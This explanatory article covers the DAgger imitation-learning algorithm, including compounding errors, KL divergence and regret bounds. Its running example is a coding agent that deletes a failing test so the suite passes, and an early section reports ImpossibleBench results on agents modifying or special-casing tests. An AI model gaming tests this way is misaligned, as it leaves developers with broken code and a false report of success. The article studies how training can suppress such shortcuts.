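# DAgger: imitation learning with expert corrections, and how far it suppresses unwanted actions

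## Learning from an expert's actions

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from examples of an expert doing it. It is useful because people can often demonstrate a task that they can neither program nor capture in a score. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, give driving a car and tying a knot as examples. One of the earliest successes was ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project of the 1980s, in which a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to steer a vehicle from camera images.

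DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is an imitation-learning algorithm that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011. It lets the learning system act for itself, asks the expert for the right action in each situation the system encountered, and trains the system on all the answers so far. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents built on large language models, which write code and run commands over many turns. The expert names only right actions, which may be enough to teach the system the task but not to rid it of wrong actions.

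### States, actions and policies

A *state* is everything about a situation that matters for choosing what to do next, such as the position and speed of a robot arm. An *action* is one of the moves available in a state. A *policy* π is a rule that gives each state a probability distribution over actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A *rollout* is one run of a policy in its environment from start to finish, which produces a sequence of states and actions.

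The *learner* is the policy being trained. The *expert* is the source of the actions the learner should reproduce, and may be a person, a planning program or a stronger model. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) treats the expert as an oracle that can be queried for the correct action in a given state, but whose way of choosing that action is hidden.

These terms come from robotics and control but apply to software agents with little change. Li and colleagues define the state as the whole interaction history (the task, the agent's earlier actions, and the output of every command) and an action as one turn, which may include written reasoning and a tool call.

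Suppose a developer asks such an agent to fix a bug. The agent runs the test suite and one test fails. A competent engineer, the expert here, would find and repair the faulty function. The agent instead deletes the test, so the suite passes but the bug remains. Deleting the test is an *unwanted action*, one that the learner takes or proposes and the expert would reject.

Coding agents do sometimes cheat on tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file", and introduces a benchmark to measure how often agents take such shortcuts. The benchmark alters the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, and agents are told to follow the specification when the two conflict. An agent that follows these instructions therefore scores zero, and any pass means the agent took a shortcut. On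 one version, drawn from realistic multi-file software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 took a shortcut in 54% of tasks. Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder modified the tests in over 79% of the runs in which they cheated.

Those rates come from 2025 models on tasks with no honest way to pass, so they are a poor guide to how often a current agent does this in ordinary work. But the problem has not gone away. *FrogNano*, a September 2026 account of training a small coding agent, includes a detector for reward hacking (passing the check without doing the job) that flags, among other things, patches that delete or relax a test's assertions.

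Zhong and colleagues tried making the test files read-only. This stopped the agents from modifying the tests, but not from cheating in other ways, such as writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected result. Hiding the tests altogether brought successful cheating close to zero, but also made the agents worse at legitimate tasks. These limitations are a reason to change the policy itself.

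### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to learn from an expert is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a learner to predict the expert's action from the current state. The training data are pairs of states and actions taken from recordings of the expert at work. The learner is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters in small steps to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the learner's output fits the expert's action.

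When the actions form a finite list, the network computes a score z for each of them, and a function called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Say the network scores deletion at 2, repair at 1, and a third option, marking the test as "skip", at 0. The softmax gives deletion a probability of 0.67, repair 0.24 and skipping 0.09. The usual loss is then the *log loss*, also called cross-entropy:

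loss = −ln π(a* | s)

where a* is the expert's action. Here a* is repair, and the loss is 1.41. If training raises the probability of repair to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11, and at certainty it reaches zero.

Santana explains where the logarithm comes from. The aim is to find the parameters that would make the learner most likely to choose the expert's recorded actions. The probability of those actions is a product over all the recorded pairs, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Writing the probability as a product assumes that the pairs are independent, but in a rollout they aren't, since each action helps to determine the next state.

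Only the probability of the expert's action enters the log loss directly. A learner that gives repair a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 whether the remaining 0.1 goes to deletion, skipping, or an action nobody has thought of. A language model has a great many possible actions, because each action is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). Li and colleagues compute the loss by adding up −ln of the probability of each token in the expert's turn, given the tokens before it. Many different strings would delete the test, and none of them appears in the sum.

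Continuous actions, such as a steering angle, need a different formula. The network outputs a single predicted action μ(s), and the common loss is the *squared error*, ‖a* − μ(s)‖². If the expert steers 10 degrees to the left and the learner steers 4, the loss is 36. Squared error is the same as the log loss, up to constants, when the policy is a bell curve of fixed width centred on μ(s). However, minimizing it can average good actions into a bad one. Suppose an expert driver avoids a tree by steering 10 degrees left half the time and 10 degrees right the other half. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is zero degrees, which the expert never chose and which steers the car into the tree.

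Both losses are limited by their training data. The pairs come from states that the expert visited, but a learner that makes mistakes will reach other states. This mismatch is known as covariate shift.

### Demonstrations, corrections and preferences

Recording the engineer at work is only one way to use her time, and what she can teach depends a good deal on the method.

A *demonstration* shows what the expert does in the states she reaches herself. The engineer takes the bug report, reads the failing test, repairs the function and finishes. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes this as absolute feedback and observes that it usually covers an entire episode, while a correction covers a few steps. A demonstration gives the learner a complete route to a good result, but it isn't connected to anything the learner did. *Reward Learning from Multiple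 Feedback Types* (2025) defines it as independent of any particular trajectory. If the engineer never deletes a test, her recordings contain no state in which a test has just gone missing, so they don't show the learner what to do in that state.

A *correction* is the action the expert gives for a state that the learner's own behaviour reached. The learner therefore gets the right action for states where it goes wrong. For example, the agent runs the test suite, perhaps after some clumsy edits, and proposes to delete the test. The engineer's correction is "repair the function". If the agent has already deleted the test, her correction is "restore it".

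Whether a rejected action is kept depends on how the data is recorded. In Santana's description of DAgger, the expert in effect considers whether she agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. The dataset records only the state and the expert's action, so the pair would be the same if the learner had proposed that action itself.

A *preference* is a judgement about which of two actions is better in the same state. Here the engineer marks repair as better than deletion, so the unwanted action now appears in the data, labelled as the worse one. Methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) train on such pairs. But a preference is only relative. The engineer might prefer skipping the test to deleting it, because a skipped test is easier to find again, but the pair does not record that she would reject both. It also contains no information about any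 other action.

These forms of feedback are less distinct than their definitions suggest. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats each of them as a choice from a set of options: a comparison picks one of two trajectories, while a demonstration picks one of all possible trajectories. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) assumes that whatever a person does to teach a robot is an intentional improvement, and trains a reward model (a function that scores behaviour) to rate it above nearby alternatives. On this reading, a demonstration also gives a lot of evidence about what not to do. The engineer's demonstration, for example, is evidence against deleting the test, since she could have done so and didn't.

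Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared forms of feedback by how far each narrows down the reward functions the expert might have in mind. With a limit of five queries, demonstrations narrowed them down most, because each one implies that the expert's choice was at least as good as many alternatives, while a comparison or a correction adds a single constraint. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them down most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations.

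These results concern inferring a reward in a simulated environment, and they assume that the expert chooses well among the alternatives. Behaviour cloning raises the probability of the recorded action without inferring anything about the actions the expert passed over. The same is true when the recorded action is a correction. Larian and colleagues interpret a correction as a local comparison between the improved behaviour and what the learner did, but this interpretation holds only if the learner's action was kept and the expert was rejecting it. An engineer who answers with one good repair may have had no objection to the different repair that the agent proposed.

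### On-policy data and the two directions of KL divergence

Data are *on-policy* when the current learner produced them. The term can apply to the states, the actions, or both. Li and colleagues write several training methods in a common form, where each method raises ln π(a | s), multiplied by a weight, for the actions in its data. The methods differ in the weight and in where the states and actions come from.

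| Method | States from | Actions from | Weight on each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | expert | expert | always 1 |
| DAgger | a mixture that shifts from expert to learner | expert | always 1 |
| Reinforcement learning (policy gradient) | learner | learner | how much better the action is than the policy's average |
| On-policy distillation | learner | learner | ln of the expert's probability over the learner's |

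The weight in the last two rows can be negative, and a negative weight lowers an action's probability. DAgger's states are mostly or entirely on-policy, but its actions come from the expert and its weight never drops below one. The agent's decision to delete the test affects training only by determining which states come next.

The last row is closely tied to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

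KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Osa and colleagues point out that it is not symmetric, because it averages over actions drawn from the first distribution, p. The *forward* KL, KL(expert ‖ learner), therefore averages over the expert's actions, while the *reverse* KL, KL(learner ‖ expert), averages over the learner's.

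For distributions that nearly agree, the order hardly matters. Santana compares probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.6 and 0.4 and gets 0.022; swapping the two distributions gives 0.023. The order matters more when one distribution gives a high probability to an action that the other almost never takes. This happens with the two-action agent if the learner repairs with probability 0.7 and deletes with probability 0.3, while the expert nearly always repairs but deletes now and then because some tests really are obsolete.

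| Expert's probability of deleting | Forward KL (expert ‖ learner) | Reverse KL (learner ‖ expert) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 0.36 | infinite |

The learner is the same in every row. As the expert's probability of deleting approaches zero, the forward KL barely changes, while the reverse KL goes to infinity. The forward KL weights the deletion term by the expert's probability of deleting, so the term vanishes when the expert never deletes. The reverse KL weights it by the learner's probability, which stays at 0.3 while the logarithm it multiplies grows without limit.

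Behaviour cloning with log loss minimises the forward KL. Averaged over the expert's actions, the log loss equals the forward KL plus a constant, the expert's own unpredictability, which training cannot change. In the last row of the table that constant is zero, so the 0.36 is −ln 0.7. The two directions also fail differently when a policy is too simple to match an expert who has several good options. According to Osa and colleagues, minimising the forward KL averages over the options, as with the driver and the tree, while minimising the reverse KL settles on one of them.

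The reverse direction, which might seem the obvious choice for getting rid of unwanted actions, requires the expert's probability for whatever action the learner took. Li and colleagues note that closed commercial models do not provide these probabilities, and a human engineer could hardly estimate how likely she was to delete that test. She can easily give the action she would have taken, which is the information DAgger uses.

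The agent trains repeatedly on "repair" in states it reaches itself. Because the action probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of "repair" lowers the total probability of the other actions, but the log loss does not specify how that decrease is divided among them. This leaves open whether a learner that is shown only the right action will stop taking the wrong one.

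## Why small errors compound

A learner that has seen only the states the expert visited can go badly wrong after a single mistake. Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem around 1990, when he switched from training his driving network, ALVINN, on artificial roads to training it on a human's driving.

### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes the first version of the network, which learned to steer from 1,200 computer-generated road images. The generator drew the road at many positions and angles, and paired each image with the steering that would bring the vehicle back to the centre. The network then drove a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to switch to real images taken while a person drove, but warned that the network would also need examples of recovering from a mistake.

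Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a person steers down the middle of the road, so recordings of human driving never show what to do near the edge, where a network driving for itself will sometimes stray.

To fix this, Pomerleau used software to create the missing states. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, to make 14 extra images in which the van appeared off centre. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he pairs each extra image with the direction that would steer the van towards the point, a fixed distance ahead, that the driver was originally heading for. After about five minutes of human driving, the network could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

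The patch introduced a new fault. A shifted image includes a strip of ground that the camera didn't capture, and the early software filled it by smearing nearby pixels sideways. In a later chapter, Pomerleau reports that the length of the smear indicated the correct steering direction. The network learned to rely on this cue, so it drove poorly on real images, which have no smears. Filling the strip more realistically cut the average steering error on 100 test images by 37%.

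Pomerleau could calculate what the driver would have seen from another position, and roughly how he would have steered, because both follow from the geometry of a flat road. Few tasks allow this. For example, no formula gives an engineer's next move in a repository whose tests are missing.

### Two distributions of states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, provide the notation for an exact definition. Let d_π^t be the distribution of states at step t when policy π has chosen every earlier action, and let d_π be its average over the T steps of a rollout. Write π* for the expert and ℓ(s, π) for the learner's loss in state s. Behaviour cloning minimises the average loss over the expert's states:

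E_{s ~ d_π*} [ ℓ(s, π) ]

Once the learner acts for itself, its performance depends on the average over its own states:

E_{s ~ d_π} [ ℓ(s, π) ]

Covariate shift is the difference between d_π* and d_π. (In statistics, a covariate is an input.) The expert's action in any given state stays the same, and only how often each state occurs changes.

In imitation learning, the learner's own actions shift the distribution of its inputs, whereas in other applications of machine learning the shift often has an outside cause, such as a new camera. Nobody can sample from d_π, the distribution of states the learner visits, before there is a learner to run, and every change to the learner changes d_π too. A loss that is easy to minimise on a fixed set of states is therefore hard to minimise on the states the learner visits.

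### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose that each of the T steps costs between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of a rollout. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The proof is short if the expert always takes the same action in the same state. It compares a rollout by the learner with one by the expert. Both start in the same state and share the same randomness, so the environment responds identically whenever they take the same action in the same state. The rollouts are therefore identical, and accumulate the same cost, until the learner and expert first choose different actions.

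Let ε_t be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert in the state the expert reaches at step t. The first disagreement can fall at step t only if the learner disagrees in that state, so its probability is at most ε_t. After that the learner may be in states the expert never visits, where ε gives no information about its behaviour. At worst it pays one extra unit at step t and at every later step, T − t + 1 units in all. Adding up over the possible times of the first disagreement gives

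J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ_t ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ_t ε_t = T²ε

The last step holds because ε is the average of the ε_t, so they sum to Tε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps where the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil.

For a numerical example, take ε = 0.001 and T = 100, with an expert who incurs no cost. Suppose the learner's first error ruins that step and every later one. The chance that it has erred by step t is 1 − 0.999^t, so the expected cost is

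Σ_{t=1}^{100} (1 − 0.999^t) ≈ 4.89

If the learner recovers immediately after each error, the expected number of steps it gets wrong per rollout is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. With or without recovery, fewer than one rollout in ten contains an error. But without recovery, the learner gets an average of 51 steps wrong in a rollout with an error.

| Steps (T), with ε = 0.001 | Cost if the learner recovers at once | Cost if it never recovers | Bound T²ε |
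|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If a policy never recovers from a mistake, lengthening the rollout from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the number of steps lost. By 1,000 steps the growth has slowed, because the number of steps lost can't exceed the length of the rollout.

At 100 steps, this learner's expected loss is about half the bound, because its errors are spread evenly and the first one tends to come around the middle. The loss reaches the full bound when all the errors fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of losing all 100 steps, or an expected loss of 10 steps. Ross and colleagues cite an example from Ross and Bagnell with exactly this loss to show that no smaller bound holds for every task.

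This is a worst case. Many mistakes are easy to undo, but that helps a cloned policy only if the policy itself can undo them. ALVINN's driver could easily have steered back from the edge of the road, but a network trained only on his recordings had no examples of how to do it. If the learner can be taught to act well in the states it reaches itself, and the expert could recover from any one mistake with limited further loss, the total loss grows only in proportion to T.

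### Other reasons a cloned policy fails

A learner can drive poorly for reasons other than covariate shift. It may have had too little data, in which case its error will be low on the recordings it trained on and noticeably higher on held-out recordings. Or the model may be too simple to represent what the expert does, in which case the error will be high on both. Covariate shift can leave both errors low, because both sets of recordings come from the expert.

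*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) examines possible causes of such failures in a racing game where the learner steers from screenshots. A policy cloned from a human player left the track three or four times per lap. Its error on held-back recordings was close to its training error, and it kept failing even with a very large training set, so the problem was not a shortage of data. A simple linear model was adequate for the task, and when trained interactively with DAgger on the same number of expert examples, it soon had almost no failures. Bagnell is one of DAgger's inventors, but this comparison keeps the amount of expert data fixed and changes only the states it comes from, which is the right way to isolate the effect of those states.

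Errors caused by a learner copying its own past actions are hard to distinguish from errors caused by covariate shift. Suppose a driver brakes ten times in 1,000 frames of video, for 20 frames each time, and the learner's input includes the previous action. The rule "repeat the previous action" fails only on the 20 frames where braking starts or stops, an error rate of 2%. But a car that starts out accelerating and follows this rule will never brake.

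de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general problem, in which a learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of what prompted it. Their illustration is a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, and so do worse than an identical network whose view of the dashboard is blocked.

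De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the learner's input on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Networks with and without it reached near-zero error on held-back expert data, but those with it either needed many more demonstrations to perform the task as well or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better than the others but scored worse. In an earlier driving study that De Haan and colleagues cite, a network given the car's recent path fitted the held-back data better but averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 without it.

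Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues dispute the causal explanation in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021). In these experiments the learner can observe every relevant variable, so no hidden factor misleads it. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a model capable of representing the expert, cloning would learn to brake for the pedestrian and ignore the light. They attribute the failure to ordinary covariate shift, made worse because the learner's few remaining errors occur where each one affects the next decision. Using stronger optimisation and different models, they got reasonable performance from cloning in experiments where other researchers had reported poor results.

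The results of de Haan and colleagues partly support this, since some of their confused learners caught up when given more demonstrations. But "unlimited data covering every situation" is hard to collect when the light matches the brake in almost every frame. The two accounts describe much the same failure and differ mainly in the remedy.

The remedy for a misleading input is to find and remove it. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on many subsets of its inputs, then use either expert queries or trial runs to find the right subset. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids expert queries by varying the state in which the system starts. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets copying of the previous action and needs only the recordings. If the problem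 is instead the distribution of states, the system needs to be trained on a better one.

### When more demonstrations are enough

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes by whether the learner's model can represent the expert and whether the expert visits the states the learner will reach.

In the *easy* regime, the model can represent the expert exactly, so more demonstrations push both ε and T²ε towards zero. (Theorists showed in 2024 that cloning with log loss can avoid quadratic growth in error with T in some settings, even with limited data.) Spencer and colleagues found that several standard benchmarks fall in the easy regime. With 25 expert demonstrations, cloning matched the expert's perfect score of 500 at balancing a pole on a cart, and scored 4,605 against the expert's 4,487 with a simulated running robot. The weakest result was with a four-legged robot,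 where cloning scored 3,353 against 4,186 and the scores varied widely. Doing well on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a method can deal with compounding errors.

In the *hard* regime, the model cannot match the expert perfectly, and its mistakes lead to states the expert never visits. More demonstrations can't help there, because they don't include those states. Spencer and colleagues conclude that the learner needs an expert who will say what to do in the states it reaches. ALVINN's shifted images are a partial exception, since Pomerleau could calculate the driver's response without asking for it. When an agent deletes a test, the engineer's correction can't be calculated that way, and more recordings of the engineer's work would not supply it.

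The *Goldilocks* regime lies between these. The model is still too weak to match the expert, but the expert visits every state the learner does, if only rarely. Formally, the ratio d_π(s) / d_π*(s) never exceeds some number C. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, cloning's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most TCε or T²ε, whichever is smaller.

More demonstrations don't fully solve this problem either. A model that can't be right everywhere has to compromise, and cloning favors accuracy in the states the expert visits. Spencer and colleagues propose running the learner in a simulator to see where it goes, then giving more weight to demonstrations from those states. If the learner spends 10% of its time near the edge of the road and the expert only 0.5%, each demonstration near the edge counts 20 times as much. This method doesn't require consulting the expert again,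 and they prove that, with accurate weights, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T.

They suspect that this regime is common in practice, but plain cloning already did so well on their benchmarks that they could not show how much the reweighting helps. The method also needs a faithful simulator, and as C grows it relies increasingly on a few unusual demonstrations.

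### Exposure bias in text generation

Language models face the same problem, called *exposure bias*. A model learns to predict each token of a human-written text from the tokens before it, but when it generates text, the earlier tokens are its own. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the human writer is the expert. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 result on sequence prediction in which a predictor has error rate ε when it sees the correct previous output but must rely on its own outputs at test time. For ε = 0.001 and a sequence of 100 outputs, the formula from that result gives 4.7 expected mistakes, where independent errors would give 0.1. A wrong word doesn't always ruin a text, because a model can sometimes correct itself a sentence later. An agent's mistakes can be harder to undo because they change the files it is working on as well as the text it reads. For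 example, if it deletes a test, that test is missing from the repository at the start of every later turn.

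## The DAgger algorithm and its guarantee

The states a learner reaches change whenever the learner does, so DAgger collects the expert's corrections and retrains in rounds.

### The algorithm, line by line

Write π_i for the learner's policy in round i. Ross and colleagues give this procedure:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π_1.
2. In each round i, from 1 to N:
   - Form the mixture m_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π_i, where β_i lies between 0 and 1.
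   - Run m_i for T steps, once or several times.
   - Pair every state s in those runs with the expert's action π*(s), and call the result D_i.
   - Add D_i to D.
   - Train π_{i+1} on the whole of D.
3. Return whichever π_i does best on validation.

Under the mixture m_i, the expert acts at each step with probability β_i and the learner acts otherwise. With language-model agents, Li and colleagues make this random choice once per turn. They also try a version in which the learner acts up to some turn and the expert finishes the rollout.

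The expert labels every state visited, whether the expert or the learner acted in it. When the learner is in control, the label goes into the dataset but has no effect on the rollout. In the driving version that Bagnell describes, the system records the teacher's preferred steering angle while the car follows the learner's. The learner can therefore drift towards the edge of the road and collect the teacher's labels there.

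Training is ordinary supervised learning, with the same losses as behaviour cloning. Held-out pairs from D make a poor validation set, because D mixes states from every round. Measuring how a candidate policy performs on the states it visits requires running it and comparing its actions with the expert's.

The first round usually uses β_1 = 1, so the expert does all the acting, the round is plain behaviour cloning, and π_1 doesn't matter. After that, β can drop straight to zero or decay as β_i = p^(i−1) for some p below 1. Ross and colleagues keep the expert involved for a while because early policies make many mistakes, some of which lead to states that a better policy would never visit, and labels for those states are mostly wasted. Their theory requires only that the average of the β_i goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

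### Two rounds with the coding agent

In the example of the agent that deletes a failing test, the engineer takes every action in round 1 and fixes ten bugs. Her recordings pair each state with the action she took. When a test fails, she repairs the function, and when the suite passes, she finishes. The agent trains on these pairs.

In round 2, β is zero and the agent works on ten new bugs alone. It handles seven well. In the other three, it makes a clumsy edit, sees that the test still fails, and deletes the test. The suite now passes. In the engineer's recordings, a passing suite always meant the work was done, so the agent finishes. The engineer then goes through all ten rollouts and labels every state with the action she would have taken.

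| Round | State | Action taken | Label in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test fails | Engineer repairs the function | Repair the function |
| 1 | Suite passes, all tests present | Engineer finishes | Finish |
| 2 | A test still fails after a clumsy edit | Agent deletes the test | Undo the edit |
| 2 | Suite passes, one test missing | Agent finishes | Restore the test |

More recordings like those of round 1 would never have produced the last row, and training on them alone leads the agent to the wrong action. Retraining now uses all twenty rollouts. The deletion appears in the data only as input, in the history leading up to the last state.

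In round 3 the agent may delete a test and then restore it with the wrong contents. The engineer labels this new state too.

Suppose the agent trained only on the newest rollouts. If it had stopped deleting tests by round 5, the round 5 data would contain no missing tests, and a policy trained on those data alone could easily go back to finishing when a test is missing. Aggregation prevents this kind of forgetting, as Bagnell points out. It also connects DAgger to theory about learning from a changing stream of problems.

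### The reduction to no-regret online learning

In *online learning*, a learner chooses a policy in each round, then sees that round's loss function and incurs the loss. The loss functions may change between rounds in any way, even adversarially. The learner's *regret* is the gap between its average loss and the average loss of the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. An algorithm is *no-regret* if this gap goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

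Ross and colleagues turn imitation learning into such a game by choosing the loss functions. With β = 0, the loss in round i is

ℓ_i(π) = E_{s ~ d_π_i} [ ℓ(s, π) ]

The current learner π_i determines the states, and we can then score any policy π on them, including policies that would never have reached them. The learner's own loss is ℓ_i(π_i), measured on the states it visits itself. Behaviour cloning does not control this loss.

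Retraining on everything is an online-learning algorithm called *Follow-The-Leader*, which always picks the policy with the lowest total loss so far:

π_{i+1} = the policy that minimises ℓ_1(π) + ℓ_2(π) + … + ℓ_i(π)

If every round contributes the same amount of data, minimising this sum is the same as minimising the training loss on the aggregated dataset.

The proof of the core inequality takes two steps. Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, and γ_N the regret after N rounds. Then

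min_i ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ ε_N + γ_N

The first inequality holds because the smallest of N numbers can't exceed their average. The second follows from the definition of regret. So at least one of the N policies has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states it reaches itself.

With plenty of data per round, ε_N is just the training loss that the best available policy achieves on the final dataset.

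### How fast the regret shrinks

The argument depends on γ_N going to zero, and Follow-The-Leader achieves this when the loss is *strongly convex* in the policy's parameters. A strongly convex loss is bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least some α > 0 everywhere. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, give an explicit rate. If the loss never changes faster than a slope G, then

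γ_N ≤ (G² / 2α) · (ln N + 1) / N

If F_n is the sum of the first n losses, total regret equals the sum over rounds of F_n(π_n) − F_n(π_{n+1}), the amount by which retraining lowers the total loss in each round. Since π_n already minimised the first n − 1 losses, only the newest loss can move the minimum away from it. The slope of that loss is at most G and the curvature of F_n is at least nα, so retraining in round n lowers the total loss by at most G²/(2αn). Summing 1/n over N rounds gives at most ln N + 1, and dividing by N gives the bound.

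When G²/(2α) is 1, the regret is at most 0.33 after 10 rounds, 0.056 after 100 and 0.008 after 1,000. Because DAgger aggregates the data, each new round is a smaller share of the total, so the policy changes less from round to round, as far as the training problem allows.

The proof requires low regret, and Ross and colleagues note that the reduction works with any no-regret algorithm. A developer could therefore replace full retraining with a no-regret algorithm that makes a small update each round.

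If the expert acts some of the time, the states come from the mixture and the inequality needs a correction. A rollout of T steps escapes the expert's influence entirely with probability (1 − β_i)^T, which is close to 1 only when β_i is well below 1/T. Ross and colleagues therefore add a penalty of

(2ℓ_max / N) · [ n_β + T Σ β_i ]

where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss, n_β is the number of early rounds in which β_i exceeds 1/T, and the sum runs over the later rounds. For T = 100 and β_i = 0.5^(i−1), the bracket comes to about 8.6. For β_i = 0.9^(i−1) it approaches 54, so a slow schedule needs many more rounds before the guarantee means anything.

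### Recoverability

A low rate of disagreement is only useful if disagreements are cheap. Let Q_t(s, a) be the expected cost from step t onwards when the learner takes action a in state s and the expert acts from then on. *Recoverability*, u, is the most that a single wrong action can add:

Q_t(s, a) − Q_t(s, π*(s)) ≤ u

for every action a and every state s that the learner reaches at step t. Let ε now be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert, averaged over the learner's own states. Ross and colleagues prove that

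J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The proof hands control from the learner to the expert at different times. Let h_t be the policy that follows the learner for the first t steps and the expert afterwards, so that h_0 is the expert and h_T is the learner. The total gap splits into T pieces:

J(learner) − J(expert) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [ J(h_t) − J(h_{t−1}) ]

The learner acts for the first t − 1 steps under both h_t and h_{t−1}, so both reach step t with the same distribution of states. At step t the learner acts under h_t and the expert acts under h_{t−1}. After that, the expert acts under both. The costs can differ only if the learner disagrees with the expert at step t, which happens with probability ε_t, and then by at most u. Each difference in expected cost is therefore at most uε_t, and since the ε_t average to ε, the T differences sum to at most uTε.

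The expert's ability to recover limits the damage even when the learner is the one acting, because the sum counts every disagreement separately. If the learner deletes a test and then fails to restore it, the deletion adds at most u to the sum and the failure to restore it adds at most another u.

Suppose the agent works for 100 turns and disagrees with the engineer on 1% of them, or about once per rollout. With version control, she could restore a deleted test in a turn or two, so u might be 2, and the agent's expected cost exceeds hers by at most 2. Without a backup, the deletion might spoil every remaining turn, so u can be as large as 100, which raises the bound to 100. u never needs to exceed T, and when it equals T, DAgger's bound is no better than the T²ε bound for cloning.

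Since u is a maximum, a single irreversible command that the agent could issue is enough to make it large, even if the agent almost never issues it. The bound is pessimistic for such an agent, but it correctly reflects that the disagreement rate doesn't distinguish a harmless slip from a disaster. (AggreVaTe, a later algorithm from the same group, trains on the cost of each action for this reason.)

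*Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) assumes that a model writing code over several turns is "one-step recoverable", meaning that one bad attempt reduces performance by at most a fixed amount, however many turns there are. This is reasonable if the next turn can replace a faulty program with a correct one, but less so for an agent that can also destroy files. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) also includes the teacher's recoverability in its regret analysis.

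### What the guarantee requires

The two results fit together if the training loss is at least as large as the probability of disagreement. Log loss qualifies when the expert always takes the same action in a given state, because −ln p is never less than 1 − p. With unlimited data per round, and a number of rounds N that grows roughly in proportion to uT, the best policy in the sequence then satisfies

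J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with T.

Each round has a limited number of rollouts, m, so Ross and colleagues add ℓ_max √(2 ln(1/δ) / (mN)) to the bound on the loss, which then holds with probability 1 − δ. With T = 100, a maximum loss of 1 and 95% confidence, reducing this term to 1/T takes about 60,000 rollouts in total. They expect that using strong convexity more fully could reduce this to the order of T ln(T/δ), which is about 760 here, ignoring unknown constants. Their experiments got good results from 20 rounds, so these figures are a poor guide to how much data DAgger needs in practice.

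Strong convexity is the assumption that modern learners most clearly break. It holds for a linear controller trained with squared error and a penalty on large weights, but not for a neural network. Bagnell acknowledges that formal results exist only for a few kinds of model, such as linear predictors and kernel machines, but reports that the approach works remarkably well with other models.

Counting mistakes directly is also not an easy way to avoid the need for convexity. In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, Li and Zhang (2022) construct tasks where the loss is the number of disagreements and no learner that picks a policy from the given class each round can drive its average regret to zero. They solve this by letting the learner choose random mixtures of policies. The more common workaround is to replace the count with a convex loss, but when no policy fits the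 expert perfectly, the policy with the lowest convex loss may be quite different from the one with the fewest disagreements.

Another approach is to assume that the class of policies contains the expert's own. Under this assumption, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a guarantee for a log-loss version of DAgger that uses a different online learner.

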